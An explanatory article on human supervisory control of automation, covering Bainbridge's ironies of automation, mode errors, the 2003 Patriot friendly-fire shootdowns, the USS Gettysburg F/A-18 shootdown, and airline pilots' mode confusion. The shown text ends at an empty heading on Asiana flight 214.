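# Keeping operators informed and alert: interface feedback, complacency and whole-system analysis of automation

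## What does an operator do when a machine does most of the work?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed, instead of working the controls directly. Airline pilots fly most of a route this way, and ships' officers, nuclear control room operators and air-defence crews spend much of their time doing it. Drivers do it when they switch on cruise control, as do office workers who hand a job to an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps by itself). Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have written extensively about what this role demands of people and why a machine that works well can leave them poorly prepared to take over when it stops working.

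*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory primer for air-defence staff, traces the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his interest in the delay in radio contact with distant spacecraft. A controller on the ground cannot steer a vehicle whose signals take minutes or hours to arrive. Sheridan proposed that people on the ground set the goals and a computer on board make the moment-to-moment adjustments. The same division now appears where there is no delay, because computers can do some things that people cannot do, do badly, or can do only under a heavy workload.

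### The supervisory control loop

In manual control, the operator moves the controls and sees the result. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes this in terms of control theory: a system has a desired state, a means of moving towards it, and a feedback loop that compares the actual state with the desired one to allow further correction. A driver who holds 110 km/h by watching the speedometer and adjusting the accelerator does the comparing in this loop.

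Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed but slows the car behind slower traffic. The driver gives a command by setting a speed and a following distance, and the computer carries it out by reading the radar and adjusting the throttle and brakes many times a second. The driver gets feedback from the dashboard, which shows the set speed and a symbol for any vehicle the radar has detected, and from watching the road and feeling the car slow. If a lorry cuts in too close, the driver intervenes by braking, which on most cars suspends the system, and then gives a new command to restart it. There are therefore two control loops, a fast one through the computer and a slow one through the driver. The slow loop is part of the definition of human supervisory control that Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan give in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, in which the operator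 interacts with the computer only intermittently.

The car is a favourable example of supervisory control in one respect, because the driver can see the road directly through the windscreen. An operator in a reactor control room or a missile van learns about the process mostly through the computer that controls it, so a single fault can corrupt both what the computer does and what it reports.

Sheridan listed five functions that operators keep in many kinds of system, and a driver using cruise control performs all five. The driver plans by deciding whether the road suits cruise control, teaches the computer by setting speed and distance, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from experience, for example that the radar tends to lose the car ahead on tight bends. Hawley and colleagues add that few automated systems leave people with none of these functions.

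### Terms

The literature on supervisory control relies on a small vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the road |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | A state of an automated system in which it pursues certain goals and responds to inputs in a certain way | In one mode the cruise control keeps its distance from the car ahead; in another it holds the set speed whatever is in front |
| Feedback | Information the system gives the operator about its state, goals, actions and limits | A symbol lights up when the radar picks up a vehicle |
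| Situation awareness | Perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next | The driver sees brake lights, takes them for the tail of a queue and expects to stop |
| Complacency | Checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant | After months of uneventful trips, the driver reads messages with the cruise control on |
| Automation bias | Following automated advice, or failing to act because none came, despite available evidence that the automation is wrong | The driver follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign |
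| Residual functions | The tasks that remain with people once designers have automated everything else, whether or not anyone planned them | Noticing that slush has covered the radar falls to the driver, though nobody designed it as a job |

A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode. For example, a driver makes a mode error by not braking because they expect the car to keep its distance, when the active mode only holds a set speed.

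Writers often confuse complacency with automation bias. Hawley and colleagues describe complacency as unwarranted overtrust and automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance, which makes the two hard to tell apart. They are easier to distinguish if complacency refers to what operators check and automation bias to what they decide. To fairly call an operator complacent, one must first work out how much checking would have been enough, which complicates the experimental evidence on complacency.

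### Approval and veto

An operator may have to approve a machine's action or may only be able to veto it, and the two roles differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. On Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, a level-five computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, while a level-six computer goes ahead unless the operator objects within a limited time. Cummings and colleagues call the first arrangement management by consent and the second management by exception. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, has a mode of each kind.

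An operator who is distracted, confused or out of contact blocks every action under an approval rule and lets every action through under a veto rule. Which failure is worse depends on the task. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, an account of more than 35 years' work with the Patriot system, holds that engagements against ballistic missiles are too complex and too short for people to take part directly, so a strict approval rule there could mean no defence. But a veto is worth little if the operator cannot, in the time allowed, learn anything that the computer has not already taken into account.

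Higher on the scale, the levels differ in when the operator gets feedback. At level seven the computer acts and then always informs the operator. At level eight it informs the operator only on request, and at level nine only if its own program calls for it.

The phrase "human in the loop" obscures most of this. Hawley uses it only for systems in which people keep key functions and make all or most decisions, and he uses "on the loop" for supervisory control, but others are less careful. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase as applied to AI decision systems, distinguishes an information loop from a control loop. Someone whose colleagues keep them "in the loop" hears what is going on and normally need not act, whereas a person in a control loop gives instructions that change what the machine does. A buyer or legislator who reads that a system has a human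 in the loop cannot tell which is meant. It is more useful to ask, as Wilson and colleagues do, whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it or waits until somebody tells it to act.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of what automation does to operators, deals mainly with process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge described a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and wants to remove them. Designers also make errors, which can become a major source of operating problems. They can't automate everything, so the operator is left with whatever was too hard to automate, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Designers often give little thought to supporting these tasks. The operator's job is then essentially to watch the machine and take over from it, and she argued that automation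 undermines people's ability to do either.

Taking over from a machine requires physical skill, which fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may make the process oscillate around its target, as a beginner would, and may then be unable to tell whether the fault or their own control is causing the oscillation. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they retain little from a classroom course without practice. Operators also need to know the plant's current state, which takes time to learn. In manually run plants, they might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to do this. An operator who must suddenly take over an automated plant doesn't have that time and acts on minimal information. By then something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill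 and a lighter workload than usual.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, in which people look out for rare signals, to argue that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, operators cannot check its decisions as they come, only judge whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can.

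She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training because they rarely need manual intervention, although people usually hope automation will reduce training. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies rather than set responses. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. The supervisors of her day had also learned their skills as manual operators, and later generations would not have that experience.

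Bainbridge reported no experiment, and she put some of the claims more strongly than others have. She called sustained monitoring impossible, while Hawley and colleagues, citing a 1982 book on vigilance, call it difficult. The research she reviewed on computer assistance is mixed. Ephrath and Young found that manual control gave better performance on a single control loop, but an autopilot gave better performance in a cockpit simulator, where there was more to do. An experiment by Wickens and Kessel supports her more directly, because operators who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than operators who monitored an automated one. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, Strauch describes that experiment and judges the problems still unresolved. He counted 1,800 scholarly works that cite her, which is better evidence of her influence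 than of her correctness.

It is less clear how far the argument applies beyond control rooms and cockpits. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* with office automation in mind. They found a familiar sequence in which people come to rely on the system, lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity and struggle to react when the technology fails. They also caution that most of this research concerns the control of complex technical systems and does not apply directly to office processes.

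### The whole system

Bainbridge's remedies already reach well past the control panel. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, which is a matter of procedure; practice on simulators, which is training; and automatic systems that fail obviously, which is software design. None of these can be judged alone, since the amount of simulator practice that operators need depends on how often the software leaves them in charge. The sensible unit of analysis is therefore the whole system as it will actually work, which has these parts:

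- hardware, such as sensors, controls and the machinery itself
- software, including its modes and displays
- the crew, with its numbers, experience and division of labour
- procedures for normal and abnormal operation
- training, before and during service
- doctrine, meaning the organisation's standing rules and guidance on how people use the system, in which mode, by whom and on whose authority
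- command arrangements, meaning who gives orders to whom and by what route

Norman made the same case in 1989, and his list included the crew's social structure and the overall goals of the task. He argued that fixes aimed at one part of the system tend to improve that part but may create new difficulties elsewhere.

One of his examples involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, killing the captain. The first officer had noticed that the approach was too low and said so. The captain did not answer, but he hardly ever answered, he often flew low, and he was the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. The first officer did not realize that the captain was incapacitated, possibly already dead. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, in which captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach, a quarter of the aircraft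 hit the ground. On Cape Cod, crew habits and the first officer's position as the captain's new employee kept the observation from having any effect, and an analysis confined to equipment would have missed both. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 likewise had causes in several parts of the system.

Opinions differ on which parts of the system matter most. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, treats brittleness and opacity as design problems that arise upstream of the operator, and holds that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. Hawley, from long experience, thinks the technology may be the easiest component to fix and the people and organisations the hardest. These views are compatible, because design limits what an operator can see and stop, while training and doctrine determine how well the operator works within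 those limits. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) offers a caution for anyone trying to tighten all the parts at once. It argues that human factors engineering often treats variation in how people work as a liability, even though its own solutions, including procedures and training, depend on that variation.

### Too little feedback, or only good news

In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the resulting pull to the right until it reached the limit of what it could correct. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman supposes that a first officer flying by hand would have mentioned having to correct more and more. He concludes that the problem was the lack of continual feedback to the crew, not the automation itself. The comparison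 is a thought experiment, and his own Cape Cod case shows that a human partner can fall silent too. Still, it illustrates that a display needs to draw attention to data as well as make it available. The pilots could have seen the autopilot's corrections, because it moved the same control wheel that they used, but nothing alerted them to the movement.

Too much feedback can also be a problem. Norman conceded that the systems of his time gave either too little information or so much that it was like having a nagging back-seat driver, and that nobody yet knew how to make automatic devices give feedback well.

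In a later essay on automated cars, Norman restates his argument, saying that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors become complacent over hundreds or thousands of hours in which it works. Bainbridge had expected a similar problem with displays. Operators will not watch a screen if a failure is very unlikely, and information presented so well that it needs no thought may teach them little about the process. Too little feedback therefore leaves operators unsure what is happening when they have to act, but feedback that only reassures them gives them a reason to stop looking. For example, a driver who has found the dashboard symbol correct on every trip for a year has little reason to check it against the road, but the symbol will look the same if the radar picks out the wrong car.

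## What caused the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The following year Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how such incidents had become almost inevitable in his branch. Boards of inquiry had already examined the details, so the laboratory looked for causes in design, training, personnel policy and command as well as in the crews' actions.

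Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports the laboratory's count of 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war. Nine succeeded against ballistic missiles and two were against the friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18%. With only 11 engagements, a 95% confidence interval around that rate runs from roughly 2% to 52%. The rate also does not measure how often Patriot misidentified aircraft, because it excludes friendly aircraft that the radars tracked but nobody fired on.

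### Where the automatic mode came from

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer detects and classifies an object but does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, regards the semi-automatic mode as a modest step on from Hawk, the Army's previous missile system, and the automatic mode as a much bigger one. One of the prime contractor's engineers told him that the designers had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard.

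The Army briefly deployed Safeguard, the first operational US anti-ballistic missile system, in the 1970s to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once somebody gave permission to begin, the computer controlled the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, because anyone using it would already have accepted enormous risks. Patriot works much lower down, in airspace that ballistic missiles share with friendly aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. There are more ways to mistake one object for another there, and a mistake may kill a friendly crew. Hawley describes the logic Patriot borrowed from Safeguard as brittle, because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. It also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, so in practice they could only let the automation run or stop it.

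The designers included the automatic mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use that mode. This changed after upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which need a faster response than the semi-automatic mode allows. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic and fired at Iraqi Scuds. The number they hit is disputed. Theodore Postol told a House committee in 1992 that optical evidence indicated high miss rates. The Army still considered the campaign a success, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Over the following years, it kept the automatic mode, put less experienced people in the crews and gave them less training.

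### The Tornado

The Tornado was the first of the two aircraft lost. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the Patriot battery. The rules of engagement allowed a battery to defend itself against such a missile without asking permission. The Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide, and they fired. Both of the Tornado's crew died.

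To reject the classification in that time, the operators would have needed a reason to doubt it. In Hawley's description of the engagement process, the radar classifies the object, and people apply outside information and context, such as knowledge of where friendly aircraft are flying. A crew of two in a van has little chance to gather such information after a warning appears, so they must already have it, or someone must be ready to give it to them at once.

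### The F/A-18

The second shootdown followed from a precaution that commanders adopted because of the first. As Hawley reconstructs it, the sequence was as follows:

1. Commanders wanted a second look before any further engagement, so units dropped their launchers to standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until a launcher returned to ready.
2. Electromagnetic interference led the radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
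3. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare to fire.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become available fired.
5. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which has its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. The seeker searched for the missile, found the F/A-18 instead and steered into it.

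The director's order would have done what he intended in semi-automatic mode. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, so this was a fatal mode error. With the standby rule, commanders had also turned a launcher setting for preparing equipment into the only way to withhold consent to fire, without changing the setting's name or the words of the order. This illustrates Norman's warning that a repair to one part of a system can create a difficulty in another.

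Hawley's two accounts of this incident differ in a way that matters for prevention. In 2007 he wrote that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he wrote that there was a false track and the aircraft happened to be nearby. If the computer misread a real aircraft, a better check of the aircraft's identity might have saved it. But if the track was false, it had no aircraft behind it to identify, and the crew would have had to doubt that the target existed. The 2017 account is more detailed, and it explains how a missile fired at a false track could hit a real aircraft.

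An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement after launch. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to engage anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for units to get permission. No more missiles came during the campaign, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

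### The laboratory's explanation

Hawley's team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train and operate. The team presented its findings as a causal diagram that runs from design decisions to crew behaviour.

The first cause in the diagram is what the team called undisciplined automation, or automating functions without enough regard for the effect on human performance. Patriot's operators had to do whatever the computer could not. During design and testing, almost nobody identified these tasks or checked whether people could perform them. Nor did anyone work out how to train operators for them, or how reliable the crew and equipment would be when making decisions together.

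Another cause was that crews were not told about a known weakness in Patriot. A series of operational tests had shown the Army that the system sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. Developers looked for technical remedies, including more artificial intelligence, but their software upgrades did not fully solve the problem. Information about the weakness did not reach operator training, tactics or the units' standing procedures, and crews went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a ballistic missile. The Army had assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but it had never tested whether they could, and it is hard to see how they could have without knowing about them.

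Culture and training then strengthened the crews' trust. Hawley quotes the classified inquiry reports as describing an organisation that stressed reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Units practised air battles as a routine to master, much as they practised setting up their equipment. Inspectors scored them on the routine, so crews and commanders took a good score as evidence that they were ready for combat. The Army's board criticised these rote drills and concluded that crews with such limited training should not operate a system this lethal.

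Personnel policy added to the problem because the Army tended to put inexperienced people in the two places that mattered most for a decision to fire: the battery's control van and the battalion's coordination centre. In the team's view, all this had created the conditions for automation bias before the crews, acting as the Army had taught them to, fired any missiles.

Patriot crews became supervisors gradually, rather than through any single decision, as the Army added automation over 25 years to cope with harder threats. Doctrine, training and staffing stayed much as they had been when operators controlled more of the engagement themselves.

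The laboratory's two main recommendations were to reconsider the automation, the operators' roles and the command relationships so that soldiers would make the final decision to fire Patriot, and to develop more expert crews. A month later, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, gave similar advice. It recommended that Patriot move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, with operators aware of and in control of the engagement, and that training include confusing scenarios with events that crews had not been briefed on.

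These recommendations are most convincing for ambiguous targets in shared airspace, where the automatic mode was weakest. Hawley still supports highly automated operation against large salvos of ballistic missiles, which leave a crew too little time to consent to each shot.

### Twenty years of assessments

The Army had employed specialists to prevent this kind of failure. Its MANPRINT programme, formally established in the mid-1980s, was meant to bring staffing, skills, training, safety and interface design into system development, a practice now called human systems integration. During a later software test, as the first results came in, the officer responsible for Patriot's requirements asked how 20 years of such work could have missed the problems. Hawley and his colleagues reviewed the available assessments and test reports to find out.

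They found that early assessors had concentrated on controls, displays and symbols, and on questionnaires and interviews with experienced users. Hawley considers these methods acceptable for a system that people operate by hand. The assessors kept using them as Patriot became more automated, and never discussed in their reports whether operators could still supervise it effectively or how much expertise operators now needed. Questionnaires were unlikely to reveal either problem, because people who are new to a complicated system are often unaware of the gaps in their knowledge.

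Some of the performance problems had begun to appear in test results. Officials usually dismissed them as isolated training issues that the Army could fix later, but it mostly never did. The programme's structure made the problems easier to dismiss, because separate specialists dealt with interface design, staffing and training, and no one had an effective means of combining their findings. Hawley concludes that questions spanning several of these fields, such as how a new automated function changes the training operators need, "fell through the cracks". Later methods for analysing the whole system are meant to close this gap.

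Hawley's review covers work by his own professional community, and he writes that the criticism was justified. He claims only that the problems were absent from the documents, not that nobody had thought of them. He also assigns some of the responsibility to the contractor, the Army's developers and its testers, who had all overlooked or played down the same issues.

### The PDB-6 test

The Army's main technical response was a software package called Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), designed to correct many of the deficiencies that had appeared in the war. The Army tested it in 2006 with a unit that had been training since the previous autumn. In the same test, it tried a new command arrangement called the Fire Coordination Center, a larger team in the battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser. If it worked, this team would take over the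 decision to fire from the two-person crew in the van and the battalion's existing coordination centre. The Army needed evidence that the larger team would understand the situation better and still decide in time.

Hawley's staff observed the preparations and became alarmed because the unit was completing its scheduled training events, but individuals and crews were not reaching their performance objectives. During the test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still too frequent. As in 2003, the system dropped or mismatched tracks and lost network connections, and many of the same human errors followed.

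The test is better evidence than the two wartime incidents alone because observers could watch a revised system in use. The new software did not prevent similar failures with crews trained in this way, but the test cannot show how much of the fault lay with the crews. Hawley warns that when test participants are poorly prepared, nobody can separate the effects of the equipment from those of their inexperience. Testers also rescripted events to work around weak performance, which made the results even harder to interpret. These problems made the test a poor trial of the Fire Coordination Center as well.

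An Army evaluator nonetheless concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The request to release the software largely omitted these problems. Managers had to submit a plan to correct any equipment fault found in testing, but the evaluator believed it had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands that ran training.

Some things changed after the shootdowns. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. This gives commanders the second look they had wanted in 2003 without having to use launcher readiness to get it. His team also demonstrated, with positive results, a training course built on deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on difficult tasks with expert coaching. Units then acquired some of the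 new training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the method of instruction, which the team thought was more important. At about that time, the Pentagon's director of operational testing reported that Patriot still required more expertise than the training standard provided. By 2017, Hawley reported that the Army accepted that the system was sometimes wrong and taught operators to question its classifications. But he also reported that training was not substantially longer, and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

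### How well does the explanation hold up?

Almost everything public about the laboratory's analysis comes from Hawley. The inquiry reports and the full Defense Science Board report are classified, so outsiders know them mostly through the passages he quotes. He also had a position to defend, because he had argued since 1992 that the Army would have problems with the automatic mode.

That early warning is also the best reason to think the explanation is more than hindsight. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on automation in air defence, the first version of *The Human Side of Automation*. He says a senior technical specialist on the Army's inquiry read it after the war and told him it had "predicted everything that happened". This is one person's remark as Hawley recalls it, and the published version appeared only in 2005. Even so, a warning written 11 years before the shootdowns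 could not have been influenced by knowledge of them. Hawley himself thinks specialists can predict only what kinds of error a design will produce, not how many or when.

A more serious difficulty is that the background causes, which were the Army's training, staffing and culture of trust, were present in all 11 engagements, the nine successful ones as well as the two fatal ones. Against ballistic missiles, a crew that trusts the system and acts fast is an advantage. The background causes can explain why crews were unlikely to catch an error, but not why the errors arose when they did. Explaining that requires looking at the misclassification of the Tornado, the interference on the radar and the combination of standby launchers with automatic mode.

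It is also doubtful how much lapses of attention contributed to the shootdowns, although Vane had begun with what he called a "lack of vigilance", the phrase that gave the project its name. A crew with less than ten seconds to decide may have been watching closely and still had no information with which to question the computer's classification. Hawley's published accounts do not establish what either crew looked at or could have checked. They also do not explain why identification friend or foe (IFF), the radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, failed to protect either aircraft.

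The diagnosis of automation bias holds only if the operators had information that contradicted the automation, so it depends on this missing evidence. The Army's board decided that the tactical director had such information after the missile launch, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley called that judgment hindsight bias. If he is right, the director is a poor example of automation bias, though his case may still be a good example of an organisation trusting its equipment too much. The evidence supports the laboratory's claims about the organisation better than any claim about what the operators were thinking.

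### The comparison with the Navy

People asking how the Army might have done better often look to the Navy's Aegis, another highly automated air-defence system, which is carried on cruisers and destroyers. Aegis crews work from a combat information centre with many more people than a Patriot van, and the Army modelled its Fire Coordination Center on that centre. Hawley also names nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks among the organisations that stay reliable in dangerous and unpredictable conditions, but says Patriot units do not belong on that list.

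Aegis ships have had disasters too. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Hawley lists this case and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island as widely discussed warnings that never appeared in Patriot's human-factors documents, although Patriot had much in common with the systems involved in both.

The Navy's investigation of a more recent shootdown allows a closer comparison. Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook them for cruise missiles launched by Houthi forces in Yemen. The first aircraft's two crew members ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed just behind the other aircraft. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification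 to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge a mistake firmly enough.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on repeated faults in the cruiser's IFF equipment and in Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The people on watch did not know the IFF was not working. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar on the airborne early-warning aircraft was having problems. In Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators describe an "expectation and false belief" that both Link 16 and the IFF were working properly. Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as unknown contacts.

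Gettysburg's crew had little shared experience with the strike group, having operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), a tanker shortage had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, and the cruiser took no part in planning that night's strikes. Several people in its combat information centre did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. After someone reported over the radio that the ship was shooting at friendly aircraft, the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

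The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that investigators put most of the blame on the commanding officer, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that he had low situation awareness, partly because of earlier decisions beyond his control, and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged his decision against all the information available to him. Hawley's objection to the Patriot reprimand applies here too. Information that is available somewhere on a ship may never reach the commanding officer in a form he can use. The public version of their report leaves out many of their conclusions, so it is hard to tell how they weighed this.

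| | Patriot, 2003 | USS Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the target appeared to be | An anti-radiation missile; a ballistic missile | Anti-ship cruise missiles |
| How the firing came about | A crew's self-defence engagement; an order to make launchers ready that caused an automatic launch | The commanding officer's decision |
| Weakness that operators did not know about | A tendency to misclassify aircraft | IFF equipment that was not working |
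| Training | Rote drills | Little practice with the rest of the strike group |
| Response | New software, explicit consent to fire, changed command arrangements | Software corrections, 15 training initiatives |

The comparison counts against simply preferring Navy practice. A person decided to fire on the F/A-18s, with a full combat information centre around him. A larger team helps only if some of its members know something the commander doesn't and manage to tell him, and on Gettysburg most of them shared the same false picture. The Fire Coordination Center could still be useful, but the extra people alone would not have been enough.

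Gettysburg's crew made a similar mistake without two of the factors in the laboratory's explanation, Patriot's automatic mode and its two-person van. In both the Patriot and Gettysburg cases, people relied on identification equipment without knowing about a weakness that others had already seen. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the cruiser's chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Some of the unreliability was in the software. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis after the shootdown. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF malfunction it also describes.

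Much less is known about a larger incident in March 2026, when three US F-15Es came down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that Kuwait had acknowledged it (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, 2026, *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses*). The early reports did not establish which weapon was responsible. Cumhuriyet's *Kuveyt'te üç F-15 savaş uçağı nasıl düşürüldü?* cites anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal who linked the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, while other experts suspected a Patriot battery. Nobody can say whether Kuwait repeated the failures of 2003 without knowing which weapon fired, in which mode and on whose decision.

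## Why do operators lose track of what mode the automation is in?

Airline pilots also lose track of modes, even though they have far more training and experience than the Patriot crews of 2003 had. Most research on the problem comes from aviation, where researchers can put many crews through the same simulated flight and compare what they do.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, uses "automation surprise" to mean that an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expects. Surprises often follow mode errors, but either can occur alone. For example, a pilot may press a button that is wrong for the active mode and not find out until much later. An aircraft may change mode by itself and surprise a pilot who has done nothing wrong.

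Operators predict what the automation will do from a mental model, their simplified idea of how it works. Their predictions can fail because they are mistaken about which mode is active, or because they know the mode but not how the automation behaves in it. A better display mainly helps operators identify the active mode. If they misunderstand how the automation behaves in that mode, they need better training or a simpler design.

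### How modes become confusing

A typical airliner has about 25 autoflight modes, according to Boeing researchers cited in AeroSafety World (2008). Several do nearly the same job. The magazine quotes a Boeing 757 captain's report to NASA's safety reporting system, in which the first officer set an altitude of 6,100 feet during an approach and chose a mode called flight level change for the descent. That mode takes the aircraft to the selected altitude regardless of height restrictions along the way, whereas the mode that follows the programmed vertical route observes them. Until the aircraft reaches a restriction, the descent can look much the same in either mode.

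The displays do little to distinguish the modes. Pilots select a mode on the mode control panel but read which mode is active from abbreviations on a separate display, the flight mode annunciator. Mumaw (2000) raised concerns about this separation and about the lack of clear guidance on where pilots should look when monitoring automation. A pilot who presses a button and sees it light up may feel no need to check the abbreviation.

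Some mode changes happen without any command from the pilot. The automation changes mode when the aircraft reaches a target, such as an assigned altitude, or to protect the aircraft, for example from flying too slowly. *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation* reports two studies of how airline pilots use the flight management system, the computer that flies the programmed route. Sarter and Woods found that these automatic changes, though useful, surprised pilots. A pilot who selects a mode knows that something should have changed, but after an automatic change the only clue may be a different abbreviation on the annunciator.

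The same input can also have different effects in different modes, as the order to make Patriot's launchers ready did in 2003. Rushby describes an autopilot with a dial for altitude and a thumbwheel for vertical speed. In Change Level mode, turning the dial sets a new target altitude, but turning the thumbwheel switches the autopilot to Vertical Speed mode. In that mode, turning the thumbwheel further only adjusts the rate of climb or descent. A pilot making what feels like a small adjustment may therefore be changing the mode, and has to know the current mode to tell whether that will happen.

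Pilots may also have wrong beliefs about how a mode works. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share who gave complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event. Pilots' knowledge therefore seems patchy rather than generally poor. The gaps are hard to notice because a pilot can fly for years without relying on the mistaken beliefs. The pilots were explaining events after the fact, which should be easier than working them out in flight.

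### What pilots look at

In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens had twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each fly a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator, with difficult automation events built in. The researchers tracked where the pilots looked, recorded what they did and assessed their understanding of the automation.

The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at indications of what the automation was doing. They often failed to check that the mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at the annunciator but did not work out what the new mode meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed these failures partly to displays that showed little about the automation and partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding of complex modes.

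The Boeing researchers in AeroSafety World estimated that pilots miss 30 to 40% of changes on the mode display. This estimate may not independently support the 2007 study, because Boeing also took part in what appears to be the same project. Both findings still suggest, as does the China Airlines dive of 1985, that pilots can miss information in plain view.

Pilots have some reason to look mainly at speed and altitude, since an aircraft's safety ultimately depends on them. If pilots check both often enough, they can catch the consequences of a missed mode change, but only after the aircraft has begun to do something they did not want. They then have to work out why.

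Eye-tracking cannot show all of this directly because, as Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, people can look at an indication without understanding it and can know something without having looked straight at it. This limitation applies to any design or training programme that counts glances at the mode display as proof of awareness. The 2007 study gives stronger evidence than a count of glances because it compared eye movements with what the pilots did and understood.

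### Asiana flight 214

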